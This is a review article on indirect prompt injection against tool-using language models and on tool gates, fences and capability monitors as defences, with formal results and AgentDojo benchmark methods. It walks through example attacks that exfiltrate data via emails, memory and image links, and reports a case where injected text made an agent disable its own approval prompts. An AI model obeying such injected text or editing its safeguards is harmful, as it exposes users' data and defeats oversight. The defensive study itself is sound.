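# Testing tool restrictions as a defence against prompt injection in deployed language models

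## Prompt injection and the points where tool use can be restricted

A large language model is a program that continues text. To let it do more, developers connect it to tools, which are functions, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, that ordinary software runs at the model's request. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the instructions in an email, a file or a web page that the model will read while doing a task for somebody else. The term dates from 2022. Kai Greshake and colleagues characterised the indirect form in 2023 (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*).

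Many defences try to make the model better at ignoring planted instructions, while others leave the model unchanged and restrict its tools. A tool gate is software outside the model that decides which tools the model may see or call. Some of a gate's effects follow from its design regardless of how the model behaves, but researchers have to measure the effects that depend on the model.

### One tool call, from request to execution

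Suppose an assistant has two tools, one for reading a message in the user's mailbox and one for sending email. Earlier in the conversation, the user gave it an account number. Now the user asks it to summarize the latest message from a supplier. That message contains an instruction to email the account number to an outside address, in text the user is unlikely to notice.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. First, the application, which is the software the assistant's developers wrote around the model, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with each tool's name, a description of its use and the arguments it takes. Second, the model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names the reading tool and the message to open. Third, the application runs the tool. Fourth, it sends the result, here the full text of the supplier's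 email, back to the model in a second request. Fifth, the model either writes its final answer or proposes another call. Normally it writes the summary and the exchange ends. If the injection works, the model instead proposes a call to the sending tool, with the outside address and the account number as arguments.

When a model requests a tool call, no data has left yet. The model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*), so other software has to act on the request. An attempted call is one the model proposes, and an executed call is one that runs, so a gate can block execution without changing what the model attempted. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, calls the boundary between attempted and executed calls the chokepoint, because software placed there can veto an action whatever the injected text has led the model to propose.

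Two details of the exchange limit what a gate can do. First, OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions in the model's input. Removing a tool from the list therefore changes that input, while refusing a call changes it only when the refusal comes back. Second, some calls never pass through the application. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and has usually finished before the application receives a response. A developer can leave such a tool switched off, but code in the application normally can't inspect individual calls.

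Many applications get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. An MCP server publishes a list of tools and runs the calls it receives. A client inside the application fetches the list and forwards the model's calls to the server.

### Why the model follows the wrong text

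SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by marking a slot as data, so the database engine never executes its contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that process treats the user's request and the supplier's email as different kinds of text. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges.

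Developers tag each passage with its role, such as user or tool output, and providers train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those tags register inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening, using the open-weights model gpt-oss-20b. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags at all, and 85% when every passage carried the user tag, so the scores depended on style and hardly at all on the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from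 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Such classifiers need access to a model's activations, so extending the finding to models that companies keep on their own servers is an inference, though a reasonable one.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible for models that represent instructions and data in the same vector space without enforced separation. The theorem does not give a failure rate, and in practice models often resist. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the known attempts to extract secrets through ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. The same article describes an email attack from 2025 that worked half the time in testing. A high refusal rate is useful, but it does not guarantee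 to the operator that the model will resist any given attack.

Some defences use training to make injection less likely to succeed. StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that Aljumaily and colleagues review, fine-tune a model to keep instructions and data apart. A team cannot do this with a hosted model, which a company serves over an interface and whose weights outsiders cannot change, so it has to rely on whatever training the provider supplies. Shaw describes the defender as a team that controls neither the weights nor the content that the tools bring in. The team does control the surrounding software: the prompt it writes, the tools it lists, and the code that executes the model's proposed calls.

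### Where a restriction can stand

| Place | Who decides | What the decider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model itself | The whole conversation, injected text included |
| Tool list | A fixed rule, a person, or a model that classifies the request | The caller's role or the user's request, but no call arguments |
| Division of tools between agents | The developer, in advance | Nothing at run time |
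| Check on each call | A fixed rule, a person or a second model | The tool, its arguments, and sometimes the session's history |
| Service on a separate machine | Usually a fixed rule, out of the agent's reach | The caller's verified identity, the tool and its arguments, for calls that reach the service |

The developer of the email assistant could write into the prompt that the model must never send mail while summarising. This rule would not act as a gate, because the model itself would still determine whether the rule or a conflicting injected instruction prevails. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that create no hard security boundary. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) draws a comparison with databases, which enforce row-level permissions themselves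 instead of trusting each application to respect them. Written rules also get long. Uppala estimates that an allow-list for a registry of 500 tools would take about 25,000 tokens in every request.

An application can restrict tool use by limiting the list of tools it gives the model. A summary needs only the reading tool, so the application can leave the sending tool off the list, and the model never receives its description. In Uppala's system, a proxy between the agent and the tool servers reads the role in the agent's signed token and returns only the tools that a policy file allows for that role. CapabilityRouter, one of the gates that Shaw implements, instead classifies the intent of the user's request and exposes the tools that intent requires. A version that recognises only one intent per request cannot complete a task that queries a database and then writes a file. Users and workspace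 administrators can also restrict tools themselves with OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off agent mode and limits browsing to cached pages, among other things. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting disables tools deterministically, meaning by fixed rule.

A tool-list filter does not check the arguments of a call. If the user asks for a summary and a reply, the sending tool has to stay on the list, and the filter cannot distinguish the supplier's address from the attacker's. A model can also still try to call a hidden tool if injected text supplies its name, so Uppala's proxy checks the role again when a call arrives. OpenAI's interface has an "allowed tools" setting that keeps the full list in the model's input but restricts calls to a subset. The guide recommends it for savings on prompt caching.

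MCP leaves most tool restriction to whoever runs the server. Uppala points out that the protocol has no native mechanism for restricting tools by role. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's 28 July revision, does let a server vary its tool list with the caller's authorisation, but forbids varying it as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. A conforming server therefore apparently cannot remove the sending tool from its list in response to the model opening a stranger's email. The application would have to remove it, or a check would have to block later calls to it.

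A rule like this, which withdraws chosen tools once the model reads untrusted content, is called a fence. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) works through an email summariser much like the one above, where the planted text is an instruction to make a web fetch with the user's secret attached. The fetch goes out unless there is a fence, in which case the monitor revokes the fetching tool when the model reads the email, and the request fails. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves under what conditions this holds in general. David C informally recommends the same idea, taken from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes information from that party.

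**Division between agents.** Developers can also make the drop in privileges permanent for one part of the system. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), a study on an open-source agent platform, splits an email assistant into two agents. The first reads the mail, and its only tool stores a summary. The second can send email but sees only what the first has stored. The supplier's message cannot make the first agent send anything, because that agent has no tool for sending. The message might still influence the second agent through the summary. The study therefore requires a fixed format for the summary, with fields for sender, subject, body summary and action items, to strip out persuasive framing. This format only constrains the text passed to the second agent, so it gives weaker protection than withholding a tool.

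**The call check.** A call check runs once the model has proposed a specific tool call. For the email assistant, it would cover the sending tool, the recipient, the body containing the account number, and possibly a record that the session has read outside mail. The check in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, applies deterministic rules to the tool's name and arguments, a cost estimate, the results of injection detectors and the state of the session. A much simpler rule that refuses any recipient outside a list of approved addresses would be enough in the email example, but it would also block a legitimate first message to a new contact. Shaw's TypeChecker includes a similar rule, alongside others against destructive database commands.

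A second model can replace the rule. Shaw's LLMJudge compares each proposed call with the user's original request and returns a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. In principle, it can handle the new contact. But the judge is also a language model, and the arguments it reads may contain the attacker's text, so it is still somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection.

A person can also decide whether a tool call runs. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the client show the user the arguments first. Aljumaily and colleagues score calls for potential harm from 0 to 10, and in one of their designs a person reviews those that pass the fixed rules and score 8 or more. An ordinary outgoing email scores 5 and needs no approval. Once the session has read untrusted content, the threshold falls to 3, and the same email needs approval. An email carrying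 confidential data scores 10 and needs approval in either case. Because reviewers tire and an attacker can flood them with requests, the simulated reviewer in that work misses more as requests accumulate.

Kodathala (2026) argues in *aiAuthZ* that a permission system running inside a compromised process is compromised too, and moves the check to a gateway on a separate machine for which the agent holds no credentials. Every user message carries a cryptographic signature, and the gateway ties the session to the sender of the last verified message. It checks each tool call against that person's role, against rate limits, and against rules on recipients, file paths and web addresses.

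In the email example, the signature adds little because the injected instruction acts under the user's own authority. Kodathala concedes that identity does not constrain this case, so only the rule on recipients can stop the email. Identity helps when, say, a stranger in a shared channel claims to be the owner. The gateway also controls only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools of two agent runtimes switched on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Whoever deploys the system is responsible for closing that route, for instance by keeping all passwords and keys on the gateway so that other tools cannot log in.

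### Gates and defences that work on text

Other defences act on what the model reads. Some detect injected text and discard the document that contains it, while others remove only the suspect text or mark it as data. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) separates defences that act on the input, or on the model's tendency to follow instructions, from those that directly control tool execution. Products combine both kinds. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists one restriction on tool use for its Gemini assistant, a request for confirmation before risky actions such as deleting a calendar event. It also lists classifiers that filter out malicious content, reminders in the prompt to stick to the user's task, and software that removes suspicious links.

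A detector has to recognise the injection, and David C warns that an attacker can rephrase one in endless ways. OpenAI adds that the more developed attacks resemble social engineering, so spotting them becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. A rule on recipients checks the address on the outgoing message, so the attacker's wording in the supplier's email makes no difference to it.

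But a gate does not affect how the model reads the email. *LivePI* keeps a screening layer in front of its call check because the check acts only after the model has read and reasoned over the prompt. The supplier's message could still make the assistant write a false summary, which involves no tool call for a gate to refuse. OpenAI warns Lockdown Mode users that planted text can still lead to wrong answers. An answer can also leak data if the model includes an image link to an outside address and the interface loads the image. Google's software does not display such images for that reason.

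## What the structure of a gate predicts

A gate does not change how the model reads an email, so a prediction based on the gate's design must hold even for a model that has already taken the attacker's text as an order. Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey worked out such predictions in two papers of November 2026. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* covers leaks of the user's data, and *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* extends the analysis to actions the user never requested. Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, verified the theorems in both.

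### A plan, a monitor and a worst-case model

In these papers, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a plan, a fixed list of steps, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. Ordinary software runs the steps and uses the language model only where one is needed, such as for writing a summary. An injection succeeds when the model follows an instruction in the content it has read and, as a result, either issues a call outside the plan or corrupts a value the plan uses.

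Every call, and every read of untrusted content, goes through a runtime monitor, which is a call check that keeps a record between calls. The simplest version is the capability monitor. Its record is a set $C$ of tools that the agent currently holds, and it follows three rules:

- A call to tool $t$ goes through if $t \in C$. Otherwise the monitor denies it.
- A trusted input $v$, such as a message from the user, can add tools, so that $C$ becomes $C \cup \mathit{grant}(v)$.
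- An untrusted read removes a fixed set $R$ of tools, so that $C$ becomes $C \setminus R$.

If $R$ contains every tool that an injection could call, the monitor is a fence.

The attacker writes the untrusted content and, in this analysis, also chooses how the model responds to it. A function called the parser determines which text the model treats as instructions and which call each instruction produces. The arguments of that call may draw on anything in the agent's memory, including secrets. A schedule called the oracle sets the steps at which the model obeys. A result that holds for every parser and every oracle doesn't depend on how well a provider trained its model.

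Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it, fails this harsh standard because, however the text is marked, there could be a model that obeys it. Only a test can show whether a real model disregards instructions in the marked text.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference, the classical definition of secrecy, requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's secrets. This is too strict for a useful agent, because an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's free times would violate it. Counting every obeyed injection as a breach is also too strict, because an attacker who plants an order to send the calendar learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

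*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares the deployed agent with a reference agent. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model treats untrusted content only as data, never as instructions. The deployed agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also exists in the reference agent.

A leak here is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same content, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker observes something different. Write $\mathit{Act}$ for what the attacker supplies in a run and $\mathit{Obs}$ for what the attacker sees. Relative security requires that for any two runs $a_1, a_2$ of the deployed agent with

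$$\mathit{Act}(a_1) = \mathit{Act}(a_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathit{Obs}(a_1) \neq \mathit{Obs}(a_2),$$

the reference has two runs $r_1, r_2$, with the same secrets and starting memory as $a_1$ and $a_2$ respectively, such that

$$\mathit{Act}(r_1) = \mathit{Act}(r_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathit{Obs}(r_1) \neq \mathit{Obs}(r_2).$$

The attacker's content in the reference runs may differ from the content in the deployed runs, so the calendar case counts as secure because the reference sends the same calendar when it reads a genuine meeting request. But if the agent's memory also holds a password reset code and the injection makes the agent add the code to its reply, relative security fails, because no email makes the reference send the code.

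The paper points out a weakness in the definition, which compares pairs of secrets and ignores how much the attacker learns at once. Suppose the task lets an outsider submit one guess at a secret and answers yes or no, and an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. For any two possible secrets, the attacker could already have told them apart by guessing one, so the agent still counts as relatively secure. A stricter variant, uniform relative security, rules out this case, and fences satisfy it too.

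### The summariser, with and without a fence

The email summariser from the previous section is an example of how this works. It plans to read the user's account number from a trusted source, then read the email, then write the summary. The agent has two tools, Inbox for reading mail and Fetch for requesting web pages.

In the version called Leaky Summariser, $R$ is empty. The first step puts the account number in memory. In the second, Inbox is in $C$, so the monitor allows the read, which brings the attacker's email into the model's context. In the third, the reference writes its summary, but the deployed model proposes a Fetch call with the account number in the web address. Fetch is still in $C$, so the request goes out. For the same email, two different account numbers would produce two different requests to the attacker. The reference sends none, so relative security fails. This example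 also gives a concrete test case, with two secrets, one attacker input and the observation that separates the runs.

Fenced Summariser differs only in that $R$ contains Fetch, so the read in the second step removes Fetch from $C$. The model proposes the same call as before, the monitor denies it, and the software goes on to the summary. The fence does not interfere with this task, because the plan does not require fetching a page.

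The fence theorem extends the result from this one plan to every plan. It has these conditions:

- The monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call at the first untrusted read.
- No trusted input ever grants one of those tools back.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it does not decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses.

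Under these conditions, the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of the messages the agent receives. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model cannot keep obeying forever.

The proof works because the deployed agent and the reference differ only in the injected calls. The model can make an injected call only after untrusted content has entered its context, and by then the monitor has revoked the tool. The denied call therefore changes nothing the attacker can see, and the reference can wait for one step while the call is denied.

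Each condition rules out attacks that would otherwise work. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and then an email each day, and each new report restores its sending tool. On the second day, the tool returns while the first day's email is still in the context, so the model can follow instructions in that email and send the new report. Starting a new model session before restoring the tool prevents this attack.

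The single-call condition matters because a longer injection may not need a forbidden tool. If injected instructions can overwrite a value that the plan later sends, they can leak a secret through the plan's own permitted call. Running these instructions in a sandbox that discards their changes restores the guarantee, provided that reads are restricted as well as calls. The scheduling condition is probably the hardest for deployed agents to meet, because many of them tell the model when a call is refused, and the model can then try something else.

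### When the fence has to close

The word "fence" comes from processor security. Processors run some instructions speculatively, before it is clear that the program needs them, and attacks such as Spectre exploit the traces this leaves. A barrier placed just before the vulnerable code prevents the leak. That placement does not work for agents, because an injection adds a new call that leaks data, which the model can make at any time once the planted text is in its context.

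Three small agents show the difference. Each reads an untrusted email and a secret, and its plan includes a Lock command that removes the sending tool for the rest of the run.

Late Fence reads the email, then the secret, and then locks, so the model can send the secret before the lock. Middle Fence reads the email, locks, and then reads the secret. The new secret is safe, but between the email and the lock the model can still send whatever the agent's memory already held, such as data from an earlier session. Early Fence locks before it reads the email. It is secure for every parser and every oracle when each injection is a single call.

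Withdrawing tools only when the agent opens a confidential file is at best close to Middle Fence. The capability monitor avoids the gap by revoking the tools as part of the untrusted read.

### What the deployment has to supply

The theorems apply to a running system only if it meets seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Ordinary software runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or alter steps | The model itself plans a message and changes its recipient |
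| Complete mediation | The model has no route to tools or untrusted sources except through the monitor, which handles requests one by one | The agent also runs a browser outside the monitor |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read | Content arrives before the fence takes effect |
| Silent denials | A denied request has no effect that the attacker can see | An error message or public log shows the refusal |
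| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps | Displaying an answer loads an outside image |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content | A long-term memory carries text into the next session |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted inputs | The "trusted" calendar accepts outsiders' invitations |

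A 2024 attack on ChatGPT, SpAIware, broke the assumption about fresh sessions. A document made the assistant store an instruction in its long-term memory, and that instruction made it leak the user's messages in later conversations. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* models a fence that treats the stored memory as trusted, and the attack gets through. If the fence treats loading the memory as an untrusted read, the guarantee holds again.

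Visible refusals can also leak private information. Suppose a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, and an injection makes the model try to use it. An attacker who can see the refusal learns the setting, even though the tool sends nothing outside the system.

### Approvals, budgets and allow-lists

Blocking an agent from sending email is no use to someone who wants it to reply to the email it has just read. For such tasks, the developer might instead ask the user to approve the reply. How well this works depends on exactly what the user approves.

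In the Tool Approval agent, once the user approves a reply, the monitor permits the next call to the sending tool, whatever its arguments. If the model follows the injection between the approval and the planned reply, it can send private data under that approval. The injected call uses up the approval, so the monitor then denies the user's real reply.

In Call Approval, the monitor permits only a call with exactly the arguments that the user approved. An injected call can pass only if it is identical to the approved reply, so the recipient gets the message that the user wanted to send. This is secure against any injected use of the sending tool, provided the model does not obey the injected instructions forever and the attacker sees only the contents and order of messages. If the private data happens to equal the approved reply, the injected call sends it one step early, and an attacker who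 can also time the messages may learn that the two are equal. This channel is much narrower than sending the data itself.

A budget, which limits how many times the agent may call a tool, fails in the same way as tool approval. With a budget of one message per run, an injection that acts before the agent has replied uses that message to send the reset code, and the agent cannot send its planned reply. If the plan sends its own message before it reads any untrusted content, the budget is already used up when the injection arrives, and the monitor denies every injected attempt to send.

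An allow-list restricts a tool's arguments. One example lets the agent fetch only a single newsletter page, with no data attached. This blocks an injection that tries to send a secret to the attacker's site, and an injected request for the newsletter carries no secret. But an injection can make the model fetch the newsletter if a secret has one value and try the forbidden site if it has another. An attacker who can see whether the newsletter request went out then learns one bit of the secret. So the verdict that the allow-list is secure holds for the first two attacks but not for every injection.

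### Harmless tools that leak together

Leaky Summariser is secure with only Inbox, because it cannot send anything out. It is also secure with only Fetch, because no attacker text reaches it. It leaks when it has both tools, so a reviewer who approved each tool after testing it alone would miss the problem.

In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "permission laundering" for a related failure. An agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside. Each call passes its own permission check, but together the calls disclose the document's contents. Their system labels every value with the places it may be sent. A value made from several others may go only where all of them may go, so a summary of a confidential document inherits the document's restrictions.

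In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to permission rules and confirmation prompts. In their design, the agent writes a program instead of making separate tool calls. Before the program runs, a compiler rejects it if it uses a permission that its types do not declare. Code that processes confidential data must be free of side effects, so it cannot write a file or contact the network. Injected text can still influence the agent, but any code the agent writes has to pass the compiler.

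*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach any forbidden capability individually may reach one when they combine their capabilities. In the smallest example, there are three capabilities, and holding the first two together yields the third. A map of links between single capabilities cannot represent this rule, so a search of the map would miss it. The mathematics is deliberately minimal, as the paper acknowledges, but it implies that testing tools one by one does not guarantee that the set is safe.

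The proofs accompanying *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* show that a capability monitor protects against injected actions, whenever the model obeys the injection, if it keeps untrusted sources apart from the tools an injection could call. This supports splitting an email assistant into a reader and a sender, but only as a defence against injected calls.

### Unwanted actions and the invoice example

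Some injections leak no information but make the agent pay someone, delete a file or run a command. To cover these, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* introduces relative integrity, which requires that an attacker can make the deployed agent do only what an attacker could also make the reference do, given the same trusted inputs.

The definition describes each run by its sequence of trusted inputs and effects, where an effect is a tool call that the monitor allowed. If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different sequences, something other than the trusted inputs changed the agent's behaviour. The reference must then be able to produce both sequences, possibly after reading different untrusted content.

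Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent obeys whichever of four versions it finds there. The first is an ordinary invoice. The second includes an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, the attacker. The third includes an instruction to pay Mallory an additional £1,000, and the fourth an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards. Relative integrity accepts the first two. It rejects the third because no invoice makes the reference pay twice, and the fourth because the reference never deletes anything for this task.

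Relative integrity accepts the changed payee, even though the money goes to the attacker, because the plan pays whoever the invoice names. Anyone able to insert the instruction could have written Mallory in the payee field, and the reference would have made the same payment, so obeying the instruction gave the attacker no new power. The flaw is that the plan trusts the invoice about whom to pay, and the plan should be fixed, for instance by checking the payee against the user's known contacts. A tester who counts every payment to the attacker as a successful injection will therefore classify this case differently from relative integrity, though both counts can be right about what they measure.

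The order of events also matters. If a user's later message cancels the payment, an injection that delays the payment until after the cancellation violates relative integrity, even though the run contains the same payment and messages.

Relative security and relative integrity can each fail without the other. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email made the assistant put the user's data in the address of an image in its reply. Such replies normally contain images, so the action was not new, but the data leaked. In a 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot, text in a source file made the agent switch off its approval prompts and then run a harmless command. Nothing leaked, but the reference would never have run the command. The second case also shows that a gate fails if the agent can edit the gate's settings.

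The table gives the published verdicts on the small example agents, with spotlighting for comparison. "Stopped" means an injection adds nothing to what the reference already does.

| Restriction | Injected leaks | Injected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fence at the first untrusted read | Stopped | Stopped |
| Lock before the first untrusted read | Stopped | Stopped |
| Lock after the untrusted read | Not stopped | Not stopped |
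| Tools restored while old content remains | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Tools restored only in a fresh session | Stopped | Stopped |
| Budget used up before the untrusted read | Stopped | Stopped |
| Budget still available to the injection | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Allow-list of one web address | Stopped for the two attacks modelled | Not stopped |
| Approval of a tool | Not stopped | Not stopped |
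| Approval of an exact call | Stopped, unless the attacker can time messages | Stopped |
| Spotlighting | Not stopped | Not stopped |

An agent can satisfy both relative security and relative integrity and still be vulnerable. For example, a support desk might show a customer's order if the model judges that the customer's email contains the right credential. An injection that makes the model accept anyone then obtains every customer's order with a single email. Relative security holds because the reference already reveals whether a guessed credential is right, and relative integrity holds because the reference sends the same reply to an honest customer. The agent fails a third criterion, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions.

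The paper also replayed recorded answers from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with prompts. A single 18-character input had broken 43 of the 77 defences that accepted their own access code and refused a wrong guess. Comparing the credential in ordinary software fixes the problem, while a fence would only stop the desk from answering anyone.

### What the analysis leaves out

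A monitor that denies every call counts as relatively secure, because the reference runs under the same monitor and neither agent does anything, so their behaviour doesn't differ. Less extreme gates can also block legitimate work without failing the criterion. If a fence removes the sending tool from an agent whose task is to reply, for example, the reference can't reply either. Benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed when no attack is present, therefore needs a separate measurement.

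Adding a restriction can change a verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan sends a secret to an outsider by design, and an injection fetches a web address containing the same secret. The agent is relatively secure as long as the reference includes the planned disclosure. Revoking the sending tool stops that disclosure, so the injected fetch then counts as a new leak. The attacker has gained nothing from the change, so a verdict of "secure" or "leaks" alone is a poor way to rank two gates.

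A fence can block the user's task along with the attack. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. One bill in it contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. A fence on the payment tool stops the extra payment, but also stops the agent from paying the bill the user wanted to pay. Allowing payments only to a list of the user's known billers lets the agent pay the bill and stops payments to anyone else, but does not prevent a second payment to a biller on the list.

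The analysis excludes agents whose model chooses every call, which is its most serious limit for testing. Such an agent has no plan fixed before it reads untrusted content, so there is no reference to compare it with. The agents that Debenedetti and colleagues tested work this way, as do many others used to test gates. The verdict on the banking task applies to a simplified model with a fixed plan.

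Part of the argument still carries over. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* notes that a test harness like AgentDojo's, which checks every call and fetch before executing it, meets the assumptions of complete mediation and mediated reads. In such a harness a denied call does not run, whoever planned it. The further claim, that an injection gains nothing beyond what the reference would give, does not carry over, because when the model also fills in the arguments of legitimate calls, an injection can redirect an email that the task requires. For this kind of reason, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. It recommends restricting an agent that has read untrusted input so that the input cannot trigger any consequential action.

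### Predictions that tests can check

The predictions below come from published work. Those from Dongol's two papers strictly apply only to agents with fixed plans, so applying them to other agents is an extrapolation.

- **Any gate that every call passes through.** No call that the rule forbids will run, on any model, although models may differ in how often they attempt it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a study of keeping customers' data separate in shared systems, similarly argues that the rate at which models comply with injections moves with model releases, while structural isolation limits the damage when they do comply.

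- **A tool-list filter.** It will stop attacks that need a tool the task does not use. Debenedetti and colleagues, whose filter lets the model choose its tools before it sees untrusted data, expect failure when the task's own tools are enough for the attack, which is true of 17% of their test cases. They also expect trouble when nobody can know in advance which tools a task needs, and when a user gives several tasks in one conversation, because an injection can wait for the right tool to appear. *NOMOS* (2026), which compares such a filter with a call check, attributes the filter's high cost in benign utility to its deciding once per task, so that it removes tools the task also needed.

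- **A fence.** It will stop every injected call to a revoked tool after the first untrusted read, and it will also stop every legitimate task that needs one of those tools afterwards. A fence that closes later will let some attacks through.

- **A check on the origin of information.** FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels messages and tool results and executes a consequential action only if the labels satisfy a policy. Where one label covers the model's whole context, its rule for trusted actions amounts to a fence. FIDES can also hide untrusted content from the planning model, which should let it complete some tasks that a plain fence would block.

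- **A rule on arguments.** It will stop calls whose arguments fall outside the rule and should block fewer legitimate tasks than a fence. Attacks that stay within permitted arguments will succeed.

- **An approval or a budget.** Approval of an exact call will prevent substitution of the message or recipient. An injection can use up approval of a tool, or a budget, before the legitimate call does.

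- **Separate checks on each tool.** They will miss leaks that arise from a sequence of permitted calls.

- **An injection that needs no tool call.** No gate on calls will stop it. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing whose hidden text makes the model recommend that hotel every time.

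## How the tests are built and scored

To test a tool gate, researchers run an agent on many small tasks, with and without the gate and with and without an injection, and count the outcomes. Many start from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in June 2024.

### One trial, from setup to score

Each AgentDojo trial runs in one of four simulated environments. The office environment, Workspace, contains an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive full of invented data. The agent's tools read and change this data, so an email it sends appears only in the simulated mailbox.

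| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| All | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A user task is an instruction such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill described in a file. A task can take up to 18 tool calls. AgentDojo's environments have slots for attack text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as email bodies and web pages. AgentDojo also stores a correct sequence of calls for each task, and the test software fills the slots that this sequence would read, so an agent doing the task correctly will normally come across the injection. An injection's position in a tool's output also affects how often it succeeds. Against GPT-4o, injections near the end succeeded up to 70% of the time.

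The attacker's goal is also a task, such as emailing a security code from the user's inbox to an outside address. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every goal in the same environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how testers can also run each goal on its own, as if the user had asked for it. If the model fails even then, a low attack success rate for that goal is weak evidence that the defence works. Scoring is all-or-nothing. GPT-4o scored 0% on a travel goal that required it to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information, although it often did one of the two.

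Next, the tester chooses a model and a defence. Three of AgentDojo's built-in defences work on text: one marks tool outputs with delimiters, one repeats the user's request after each tool call, and one stops the run if a classifier detects an injection. The fourth is the tool filter from the previous section, a gate that has the model choose its tools in advance. Testers can also add their own gates. Kodathala, for example, inserted the aiAuthZ policy engine at the point where calls execute and gave it a list of known payees.

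When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects its answer and compares the environment before and after the run. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

### How 2026 studies use a 2024 benchmark

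AgentDojo has grown since its release to 949 pairs in version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) uses, because Workspace went from 240 pairs to 560. Workspace now supplies 59% of the pairs, up from 38%, so overall rates from 2024 and 2026 are averages over different mixtures of tasks.

Studies also differ in how much of the benchmark they run. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four environments. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used 130 pairs, and Kodathala used 20 from Banking. For each defence, *NOMOS* ran 144 pairs twice with an attack and 16 tasks three times without one, all in a single sweep. Using a single sweep helps with hosted models because a provider can change the model between sweeps. Kodathala archived the full transcripts because nobody can rerun the tests on a frozen copy of the model.

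New papers also reuse old measurements. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (November 2026) recomputed the scores of the four built-in defences from AgentDojo's published logs, so those scores describe GPT-4o as of May 2024.

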